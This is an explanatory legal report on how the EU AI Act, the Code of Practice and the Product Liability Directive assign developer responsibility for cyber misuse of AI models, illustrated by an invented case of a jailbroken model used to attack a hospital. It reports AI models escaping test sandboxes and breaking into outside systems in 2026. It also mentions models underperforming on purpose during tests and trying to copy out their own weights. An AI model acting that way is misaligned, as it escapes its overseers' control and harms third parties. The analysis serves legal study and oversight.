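# The European Union's approach to AI developer responsibility for cyber misuse

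## Two kinds of responsibility and the AI Act's duties

When criminals use an AI model to attack a computer network, European Union law places part of the responsibility on the model's developer. The main law is the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), in force since 1 August 2024. It imposes duties on developers of the most capable models and empowers the European Commission, the EU's executive, to enforce them. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 explains those duties in detail. Other laws cover compensation for victims. The Product Liability Directive of 2024 makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, including software. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped people suing for negligence, but the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

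These laws create two kinds of responsibility, a public duty and private liability. A developer owes the public duty to everyone, and a regulator enforces it with orders and fines. The regulator need not wait for harm, because a developer that skips a test the law requires has broken its duty even if nobody ever misuses the model. Private liability is owed to a particular victim who has suffered a loss and goes to court to claim compensation. A developer may therefore pay a large fine while the victims get nothing, or owe a victim money despite being in good standing with the regulator.

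The model's role in the attack also matters. A criminal can use a model to attack someone else. An attacker can target the model or its maker, for instance to steal the weights (the numbers that training produces) and run the model without safeguards. And a model that works as an agent can break into a computer that nobody instructed it to access, as happened in laboratory incidents in 2026. Only the first is misuse in the ordinary sense, because a person picks the target and intends the harm. The AI Act covers all three but treats them separately. In the European Commission's published text, *Recital 110*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, distinguishes "potential intentional misuse" from "unintended issues of control". The Act also has a separate duty to protect the model from attackers. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency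 requirements* (2026) likewise lists cyber offence and loss of control as different risks.

An invented example, the hospital case, helps show what each law does about misuse. In the EU, a developer releases a model that refuses to help with computer break-ins. Criminals open a paid account, get around the model's refusals and use it to break into a hospital's network. Delayed care injures a patient, the attackers destroy an employee's private files, and the hospital loses revenue. Nobody stole the model, and it did only what its users asked.

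### Which models pose systemic risk

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products. It treats them separately from AI systems, the working products that contain a model, such as a chatbot or a coding agent. The duties fall on the provider, the Act's word for the company that develops a model and places it on the market. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts downloads, cloud services and access through an API (an interface that lets other software call the model) as ways of doing this, and it includes companies based outside the EU. The paid account in the hospital case is therefore enough for the Act to apply to a foreign developer.

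The duties that concern cyberattacks apply only to models with systemic risk. Article 3(65), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the companies and products that link the model to its final users.

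A single attack on one hospital would hardly meet that definition. The systemic risk is that attackers will use the same gap in the model's refusals against many hospitals in several countries. Because foreseeable harm counts as much as actual harm, the provider cannot wait for an attack before acting. Its responsibility under the Act depends on what it did beforehand about this whole class of attacks.

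*Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, gives two ways for a model to enter the class. It can have high-impact capabilities, as measured by technical tools, indicators and benchmarks, or the Commission can designate it because its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes high-impact capabilities once total training computation exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. *Article 52* gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model reaches the threshold or after it becomes clear that it will. The provider can object in the same notification. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, the provider must base the objection on the model's capabilities.

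The obvious objection to the threshold is that computing power is a poor proxy for cyber skill. What a model can do inside a hospital's network also depends heavily on its training data, later fine-tuning and the tools it uses. Algorithms improve as well, so the same skill takes less computation each year. A fixed threshold will therefore cover some large models that are mediocre at hacking and miss some small ones that are good at it. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives this objection some support. It describes a narrowing gap between frontier and open-source models, and expects frontier capabilities to become more accessible to criminals. *Recital 111* calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of capabilities and the associated risk, a standard that a count of operations may not meet.

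Defenders of the rule can reply that the threshold is only a first filter, since the Commission can also designate smaller models. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The criteria are in Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*. They include the number of parameters, the training data and the computation, as well as factors more closely related to hacking, such as the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

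The reply is legally sound, but the Commission designates models one at a time, and someone has to notice a small model first. If the model's weights are free to download, copies may be widespread by the time the Commission decides. With the compute threshold, a provider can at least check on its own whether a model qualifies, before the model is finished.

### The four duties in Article 55

Article 55(1) gives providers of these models four duties. The first is to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do what it should refuse to do. In the hospital case, testers would look for the way past the refusals before the criminals find it. The European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that providers must do this work before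 the model enters the EU market.

The provider must then assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they come from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use. Use is the most important source for misuse because it includes what customers do with the model. Recital 110 mentions "offensive cyber capabilities" and describes them as ways of enabling "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use". It also lists misuse and the possible removal of a model's guardrails among the factors that influence the risk. A provider can therefore hardly defend itself by saying that criminals broke its terms of service, because it had to plan for people who would break them. Article 55 requires mitigation but sets no limit on the remaining risk. That question is left largely to the Code of Practice, which providers may rely on to show compliance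 until a European technical standard exists. Providers that do not follow the Code must satisfy the Commission by some other adequate means.

The provider's third duty is to track and document serious incidents, which are events that cause one of the grave harms listed in the Act, and to report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Where appropriate, it must also tell national authorities. The list includes serious harm to a person's health, so the patient's injury could qualify. The criminals' involvement may not rule this out, because *Recital 115*, on Mishcon de Reya's site, refers to incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, which could include criminal use. The recital also covers incidents that happen despite the provider's efforts to prevent them, so reporting an incident does not amount to admitting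 a breach.

The fourth duty is to secure the model and its physical infrastructure. This protects against attacks on the model, above all theft of the weights. It does little in the hospital case, where the criminals gained access as paying customers.

Article 55 gives victims no claim for compensation. If an attack succeeded because the provider skipped its adversarial testing, the Commission may fine the provider, but the fine does not go to the patient, employee or hospital harmed. To get compensation, victims need another law. They can bring a strict liability claim for a defective product, which does not depend on carelessness, or a fault-based claim, which does. Victims are also not well placed to complain to the regulator. In August 2026 the Commission opened a complaint tool that lets any person or company report the providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. But the dedicated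 channel for reporting infringements by model providers is for downstream providers, the companies that build their own systems on a model. Insiders can use a whistleblower tool.

### Powers, fines and dates

The Commission can ask a provider for documents and information under Article 91. If that is not enough to judge compliance, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* allows the Commission to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or to the source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted that July, allows this access to extend to the weights, the servers that host the model and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission may also have the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

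Under *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider comply with certain of its obligations, mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request mitigation only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine. The provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding and so close the matter. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation allows interim measures on a prima facie finding of infringement, including keeping a model off the market. After the hospital attack, the Commission could use these powers to have the provider close the gap in its safeguards or restrict access to the model, without having to prove that the gap caused the patient's injury.

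Article 101 caps fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the cap for providers with turnover above EUR 500 million, including the largest developers. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must hear the provider and find that it acted intentionally or negligently. In setting the amount, the Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission must impose any fine within five years of the conduct, though steps in an investigation restart that period.

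Because intent or negligence is required, the attack on the hospital is not itself an infringement. A provider that tested seriously, took adequate precautions and reported promptly has done what Article 55 requires, even though a patient was harmed. A provider that did none of this can be fined before any attack occurs.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026). If the criminals in the hospital case struck in December 2026 with a model from the spring of 2025, its provider might not yet have to meet the duties. That gap closes in 2027, and it probably matters less than it seems, since attackers who want a capable model will tend to pick a recent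 one. The European Commission says in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not enough.

In July 2026, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the AI Act but did not change the four duties, their timetable, the classification of models or the fines. It postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems, which cover sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure, to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. It also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a provider builds on its own model, so one authority now usually supervises both a developer's chatbot and the model underneath it.

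Other EU laws put duties on defenders and on the makers of ordinary software. The NIS2 Directive sets cybersecurity rules for critical sectors, including health. The Cyber Resilience Act, which will apply fully by the end of 2027, requires manufacturers to build security into their products and manage vulnerabilities. In its Action Plan of July 2026, the European Commission presents these laws alongside the AI Act and promises an EU capacity for evaluating models, including their cyber skills, in 2027. The Commission also promises guidance on how European organisations can get access to the strongest cyber models. This guidance will not add obligations for the models' providers.

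## What the Code of Practice requires on cyber offence, and its first test

Article 55 does not specify how much risk may remain. The Code of Practice requires a developer that signs it to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, test its model against that standard and hold the model back if it falls short. The rules on cyberattacks are in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake were among the chairs of the expert working groups behind it.

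Signing the Code is voluntary, and the Code states on its opening page that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the AI Act. Signatories gain a known standard, because the AI Office can check their conduct against the Code's commitments.

The Commission's list of signatories from August 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one relevant to cyberattacks. Meta refused to sign, and the large Chinese developers were not on the list either, but Article 55 still binds them.

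### What counts as cyber offence

Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, harmful manipulation and cyber offence. The Code defines cyber offence as risks from "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems". A model can do this by making attacks much easier for people who could not otherwise carry them out, or by making capable attackers much more destructive. The Code's examples are finding vulnerabilities automatically, writing code to exploit them, being used in live operations and running many attacks at once.

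Applying this definition means comparing what attackers can do with the model to what they can do with ordinary tools. In the hospital case, the model added little to the risk if the criminals could have broken in just as easily without it, but it lowered the barrier in the way the Code describes if they were amateurs who needed it at every step.

### From risk scenario to release

Before release, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could occur. One should closely resemble the hospital case, with a criminal group that buys access, gets around the model's refusals and attacks hospitals in several countries. The developer also collects information that does not depend on its own model, such as records of past incidents and the abilities of competing models.

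The developer then tests the model. A model's refusal to hack reveals little about what it could do for someone who got past that refusal, so Appendix 3.2 requires testers to be as skilled at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario. If those attackers could connect the model to hacking tools or give it more computing time, the testers must do so too. They must also guard against a model that deliberately underperforms because it detects that it is being tested. The Code gives testers access to the version with the fewest safeguards and treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer searched for qualified ones and found none.

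The Code sets lighter requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the developer already understands well. The model needs no outside evaluators if it scores no higher than this reference model on relevant benchmarks and raises no materially different risk scenario. The reference model can be one that was on the market before the Code came out, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. These rules spare developers pointless retesting, but they also mean some reference models never went through the full procedure.

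The developer uses the test results to place the model in a risk tier, which is a level of capability that the developer defines itself. Measure 4.1 requires the tiers to be measurable and to include at least one that the model has not reached. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" tier for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. The "Critical" tier above it includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The framework allows OpenAI to release a High model once it has strong enough safeguards, while a Critical model needs them during development too.

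A model that could guide criminals through a complete attack on a hospital's network would plausibly count as High. Its developer would then have to argue that its refusals and other safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The Code requires that argument to include a safety margin for abilities that the tests missed, later improvements in the model and safeguards that attackers disable. The margin matters because attackers can work on the model for as long as it stays on sale, rather than the weeks that testers have, and can share what they learn.

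If the risk is not acceptable, Measure 4.2 forbids the developer from proceeding. The developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, or restrict, delay or withdraw the model. The rule covers further development and use as well as release, and this wider coverage became important in 2026.

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including jailbreaking, the use of crafted prompts to get around a model's refusals. The refusals failed in the hospital attack, but this does not prove a breach of the Code, since no known safeguard stops every attacker. The developer would be in a much weaker position if it had relied on refusals alone, because the Code also lists filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and staged access, in which only vetted customers get the riskier functions at first.

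Measure 3.5 requires developers to monitor a model after its release. The suggested methods include collecting reports of customers who break the terms of use, looking for traces of the model in malware and on public forums, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. Developers must give outside researchers free access, in principle also to the least restricted version, and may not retaliate against those who test in good faith. Monitoring is meant to show whether the risk is still acceptable, so the Code does not require developers to catch every criminal customer. But a developer that learns of the hospital attack must consider whether its original justification still holds. If there are reasonable grounds to think that the attack has materially undermined that justification, the developer must update the model report it gave the AI Office.

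### Theft and open release

Refusals and account monitoring stop working once someone else holds the model's weights, so signatories set a security goal that names the attackers their defences should withstand. At a minimum, these include an outside group roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to EUR 1 million and serious attack infrastructure, but no access to the company at the start. They also include insiders, among them AI models that try to copy themselves out. The required defences include encryption, a register of every copy of the weights, background checks and sandboxes (closed environments for running a model). The explicit minimum does not include state intelligence services, but developers must add any other attackers they expect.

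Commitment 6 exempts a model from these security rules if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is free. The best open models are some months behind the leading ones, so developers could claim the exemption for many older models.

The exemption applies only to the rules on theft, so a developer must still assess an exempt model for cyber offence, test its safeguards and monitor its misuse. The security rules do not address the misuse of open models, because they end when the developer publishes the weights. If the developer in the hospital case had published its weights, the criminals could have retrained the model to stop refusing and run it on their own machines, and there would have been no account to close. Under the Code, the question then becomes almost entirely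 whether to publish the weights, since Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to suit the way the developer distributes the model.

### Reporting deadlines

Measure 9.3 turns the Act's "without undue delay" into days, which run from the moment the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
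| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. In the hospital case, the developer would have to report the break-in within five days and the patient's injury within 15. If the attack irreversibly disrupted the hospital's operations, the limit could be two days. The developer would then have to send updates at least every four weeks until it had dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The weak point is how the deadlines are triggered, because criminals do not tell a developer which model they used. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring signatories to review outside sources such as police and media reports.

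A more awkward legal problem with the five-day deadline is that it may apply to breaches that are not serious incidents under the Act. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Cybersecurity breaches are not on the list, so a break-in that exposes files but injures nobody and damages nothing of value may not qualify. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority where the two conflict.

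### Too lenient, or too demanding

One criticism of the Code is that it lets developers choose their own risk tiers, decide how much risk is acceptable and judge whether their models stay within that limit. Two companies could release equally dangerous models under different thresholds, and a developer under commercial pressure can loosen its own. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

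Defenders of this discretion can answer that nobody outside the companies knew enough in 2025 to set a good numerical limit, and that a fixed number would have become outdated. They can add that the discretion is limited. A signatory must justify its tiers in a document that the AI Office receives unredacted, report its test results and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. If the Commission is not convinced, it can run its own evaluation. This defence is reasonable, but it depends on the regulator having the expertise to tell a company that its threshold is wrong. In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, spread over research funding, innovation policy and enforcement, with one unit for AI safety. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) reports that the office has since appointed a lead scientific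 adviser to support model testing.

Meta made the opposite complaint when it refused to sign in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the scope of the Act. The five-day deadline for reporting breaches and the commitments about models still in development give this complaint some support. Signing is voluntary, but Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, reports that the AI Office expects them to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If so, even a company that refuses to sign would still measure itself against the Code. However, a fine has to rest on an infringement of the Act, and a court would not treat a voluntary text as an amendment to the law.

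### The laboratory incidents of 2026

These rules faced their first test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from the environment in which the company was evaluating their cyber skills and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. These incidents are closer to loss of control than to misuse, but they raised questions about the same assessments, safeguards and reports that a developer would have to produce after the hospital attack.

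OpenAI told both the public and the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, according to Bastians and Herbosch (2026) in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. They conclude that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a second case, which became known as the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

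On 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, the AI Office sent out its first formal requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). The Commission asked how developers stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. The last question is the closest to the hospital case. Virkkunen said that not every provider received a request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them.

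On 9 October, Virkkunen maintained that the existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The same day, she told the Scientific Panel that the questions on security included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she said that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules", but she named no companies.

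Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named the companies that day as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the same report, both had voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office found insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were the August letters or a second round. The topics match those of August, but Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates the requests to October and says they sought more detail on the breaches, including whether the breaches hit organisations in the EU.

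### Models that are not yet on the market

Whether the Act covers such incidents is disputed. Article 2(8) excludes from its scope the research, testing and development of AI models before they go on the market. Article 3(63) also excludes models in research, development or prototyping from the definition of a general-purpose AI model until they go on the market. On this reading, Article 55 does not yet apply to a model that escapes from a test before its release. Constantin reports that legal experts raised the research exemption in October.

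Article 2(8) has an exception for "testing in real world conditions". The Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, so it poorly fits an agent that accidentally escapes and breaks into another company's servers.

The case for applying the Act before a model's release starts from Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development. That wording would have little effect if the Act never applied during development. A provider may also have to notify the Commission before its model is finished, so the Act clearly has some effect before release. The Code covers the "entire model lifecycle" and expressly includes development before a model goes on the market. Signatories accepted that scope, but a voluntary code cannot widen the Act itself.

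The two sets of provisions may be easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests. Once a model is on the market, its provider can be held responsible for how it handled the risks of developing that model, including new versions. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 support this, since they treat all of a provider's work on a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A model that never reaches the market would still not be covered. The outcome for OpenAI and Anthropic could then depend on whether the models that escaped were versions of ones already on sale in the EU.

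Later incidents could also go unreported in this way. If an entirely new model breaks out before release, its developer can argue that there is no regulated model yet. If a released model breaks into a system but causes none of the four harms in Article 3(49), the developer can argue that there was no serious incident. The first argument would fail in the hospital case because the criminals bought access to a product on the market. The second would also fail because a patient was injured, but it might succeed for a similar attack that only exposed data.

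By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing their replies. Stanciuc also cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or be delayed until January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A case on that basis would depend on the wider reading of Article 55.

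## Defective software: the Product Liability Directive of 2024

In the hospital case, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) is the injured patient's main way to claim compensation without proving carelessness, provided the model reached the market on or after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and keeps its central idea, strict liability. The patient still has to prove a defect, which is hard when the model did what its users asked.

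### From goods to software

Lawmakers wrote the 1985 directive with physical goods in mind and left it unclear whether software was a product. Most scholars thought it was, according to Clemens Danda's introduction to *Neue europäische Produkthaftung* (Ebers, Gsell and colleagues, 2025), a German collection on the reform. Article 4 of the new Directive explicitly includes software in the definition of a product. Under recital 13, software is a product however it reaches the user, so the definition covers a model on the developer's own servers as well as a program on a laptop.

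Recital 13 also treats "AI system providers" as manufacturers. A developer that makes only a model probably counts too, because the recital covers software developers in general, and a developer that sells accounts to the public usually supplies a complete system. The recital excludes information, along with e-books and source code, but the argument that model weights are only information does not look strong, because a model causes damage when it is run.

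If the criminals had used another company's coding agent built on the model, the model would be a component of that company's product. Article 8 would let the patient sue both companies if a defect in the model made the agent defective, and either could be liable for the full amount. The model's developer would escape liability by proving that the problem came from the agent's design or from the other company's instructions. If the developer were based outside the EU, the patient could also sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU.

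Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for free will usually be exempt, and if a company builds that model into a commercial product, only the company is liable. Large developers that publish weights are less protected, because supply can be commercial even when it is free. A company that gives away weights to attract customers for its paid services could fall outside the exemption. So could a company that releases weights under a restrictive licence, since recital 14 describes open-source software as software that anyone may freely use, modify and redistribute.

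### Who can claim, and for which losses

Under Article 5, any natural person who suffers damage from a defective product can claim compensation. The patient and the employee qualify even though neither dealt with the developer, but the hospital does not, because it is an organisation. A person or company that takes over a victim's claim can also sue, so a health insurer that paid for the patient's treatment may be able to recover the cost.

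Article 6 limits the kinds of loss that can be compensated. It covers the patient's injury, including any medically recognised psychological harm. Compensation extends to medical bills and lost income, and to pain and suffering where national law allows it.

A new rule helps the employee by treating the destruction of data as a loss in its own right. Previously, Danda explains, victims could recover for lost data only as a consequence of other damage, such as damage to a hard drive. The rule excludes files used even partly for professional purposes, and there is no loss if a free backup exists. If the attackers had published the files instead of destroying them, the employee would have to rely on data protection law. If they had destroyed the files and also ruined the employee's own laptop, the claim would cover the laptop's full value, because the directive removes the old EUR 500 deductible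 for property damage, as Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

The hospital cannot recover its lost revenue under the Directive, both because it is not a natural person and because the Directive does not cover purely economic loss. The Directive also excludes professional data and property used only for work, so the hospital cannot claim for its patient records or equipment either. The hospital probably has the largest losses of any victim, but it has to rely on its contracts, its insurance or a claim based on fault.

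### Whether a jailbroken model is defective

A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that a person "is entitled to expect" or that EU or national law requires. The test is what the public at large may expect, not what the particular victim or user expected. A court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's "reasonably foreseeable use" and how the manufacturer presents the product.

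The patient can argue that criminal misuse of a capable model is foreseeable. Developers train their models to refuse such requests for this reason, and the AI Act obliges providers of the most capable models to plan for misuse. Under Recital 31, foreseeable use includes some misuse, and warnings do not make an unsafe product safe, so the developer could not rely on a ban on hacking in its terms of service. Recital 32 recognises a legitimate expectation that software's design will "prevent hazardous product behaviour". A developer that advertises its model's refusals raises that expectation.

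The developer can answer that a model which writes good attack code is working well, that security teams pay for the same ability to test their own networks, and that criminal use does not make a product defective. The directive's recitals support this argument. Recital 31's examples of foreseeable misuse are a machine operator's loss of concentration and the behaviour of children, which are far from organised crime. Recital 46 limits foreseeable use to what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which would exclude a predictable but unlawful act such as an attack on a hospital.

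Recital 46 is the developer's best argument, but it probably does not settle the matter. The recital uses the phrase to explain one presumption about obvious malfunctions, and a recital cannot override the wording of an article. Foreseeable use is also only one item on Article 7's open-ended list. The crowbar comparison does not fit a hosted model, because the developer has built in a mechanism for turning criminals away and the model stays on the developer's servers while they use it. The public can reasonably expect that mechanism to work fairly well.

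The public cannot expect perfect safety, so one successful jailbreak should not be enough to prove a defect. The claim would be much stronger if the jailbreak had been public for weeks or if an amateur could find it in an afternoon. A court might also measure the developer's safeguards against those listed in the Code of Practice, even though the Code is voluntary. Comparisons with competitors' products are less useful, because under Article 7(3) a product is not defective solely because a better one exists. The same rule applies to updates, so a developer can fix the weakness after an attack without conceding that the earlier version was defective.

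Danda raises a related problem with AI that has no fixed purpose. The reform ties product liability more closely to product safety law, which may let a manufacturer limit its liability by defining the product's purpose narrowly. Under the AI Act, for example, a company that changes a system's purpose can take over responsibility from the original provider. Danda sees a tension with Article 7 of the directive, which considers foreseeable use as well as intended purpose, and warns of contradictions or gaps in liability. It is therefore unclear whether a developer could limit its liability by prohibiting offensive security work in its terms.

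### The criminals' share of the blame

Article 13(1) limits another defence the developer will raise, that the criminals caused the harm. A third party's act does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when that act and a defect together cause the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of a third party exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability in a product. If the criminals had broken in through a defect in the hospital's appointment software, its maker would owe the patient full compensation, with no deduction for the criminals' share.

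The rule is less certain to help when the product is the attacker's tool. Article 13(1) covers any act of a third party, but it applies only once the patient has established a defect and shown that it was a cause of the injury. The Directive does not define causation, and a national court could find that a deliberate crime, by people who chose their own target, broke the causal chain between the model and the injury. Article 13(1) would not help the patient in that case, because it only preserves liability that has already been established.

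The patient can reasonably reply that the safeguards existed to stop this kind of crime, so the crime can hardly excuse their failure. The patient could add that a jailbreak exploits a weakness in the model itself, much like the example in recital 55. But that recital covers vulnerabilities that make a product less safe than the public may expect, so the argument still depends on whether the model was defective. No court can settle this under the new rules until a product they cover has harmed someone.

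If the hospital had neglected its own security, that would not reduce the patient's claim either, because the hospital is also a third party. Only the victim's own fault can reduce a claim. A court could, for example, reduce the employee's compensation if the employee had carelessly given the attackers a password.

### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the developer holds most of the evidence. Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible can have the court order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. In the hospital case, this could include the logs of the criminals' account, pre-release test results and earlier reports of the same jailbreak. The court must keep the order necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present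 technical material in an understandable form.

To reach that stage, the patient has to know which model the criminals used, which may depend on a police investigation. Article 9 also applies only to the parties in the case, so if the patient sued only the maker of a coding agent, the developer of the underlying model would have to hand over evidence only if national law required it.

Article 10 creates several rebuttable presumptions, meaning that a court accepts certain facts as proved unless the defendant disproves them. A court presumes a defect if the developer fails to disclose evidence when ordered to. It also presumes one if the product obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use, such as a glass bottle that exploded, but this hardly fits a model that carried out its users' instructions.

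The presumption in Article 10(4) is more promising. It applies when a claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving a defect or a causal link, particularly because of technical complexity, but can show that it is likely. Recital 48's examples of such complexity include machine learning and claims that would require the victim to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The patient would not have to explain how the model works, but would still have to persuade the court that a defect was likely.

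Claimants may need this help even more to prove causation than to prove a defect. The developer will argue that the criminals would have succeeded with another model or with ordinary hacking tools, and the patient can do little to prove otherwise. A separate presumption of causation applies where the damage is typical of the defect. Under Recital 47, courts judge whether damage is typical mainly by looking at similar cases, but they have no settled body of cases on jailbroken models.

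### Whether a breach of Article 55 proves a defect

Under Article 10(2)(b), a court also presumes a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements that are "intended to protect against the risk of the damage suffered". If Article 55 of the AI Act is such a requirement, a finding by the Commission that the developer had not mitigated the risk of cyberattacks would do much to prove the patient's case. Martin Ebers devotes a chapter of the German collection to whether the Directive allows such follow-on claims.

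Article 55 is mandatory, unlike the Code, but whether it is a product safety requirement is less clear, because most of its duties concern what the provider does. For example, a developer that reports an incident late breaks the law but does not make its model less safe. The duty to mitigate systemic risks comes closer to being a product safety requirement, since it concerns the danger that the model itself poses.

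It is also open to dispute whether Article 55 is meant to protect individual patients. A developer can argue that the Act's duties on systemic risk protect the EU against large-scale harm, not one patient in one hospital. But the definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health and safety, and large-scale harm to health consists of injuries to individuals. The presumption therefore seems defensible where a developer failed to mitigate a known risk of cyberattacks, but weak where it broke only a reporting or documentation duty. In both cases, the patient would still have to establish causation.

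### Defences and the duty to keep up

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. This defence could protect a developer if criminals stole an unreleased model, but it does not apply in the hospital case, where the developer sold access.

Manufacturers can also normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after release. Article 11(2) removes this defence when the defect is due to software, or a lack of safety updates, within the manufacturer's control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so a developer keeps control for as long as it hosts the model. A developer that leaves open a jailbreak discovered a year after release therefore cannot rely on the model having been safe at launch. The Directive does not require developers to issue updates, but a developer that does not issue them risks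 liability. A developer that publishes its weights is in a better position, because it is not responsible when someone running a copy fails to install an available security update.

The defence most likely to matter is the state-of-the-art defence, also called the development risk defence. The developer must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was under its control. The developer's own knowledge is irrelevant. The outcome then depends largely on how the court describes the defect. The defence fails if the defect is that the model's refusals are easy to get around, because the whole field knows that jailbreaks exist. If the defect is instead a vulnerability to one previously unknown jailbreak, the defence might succeed until someone finds that jailbreak.

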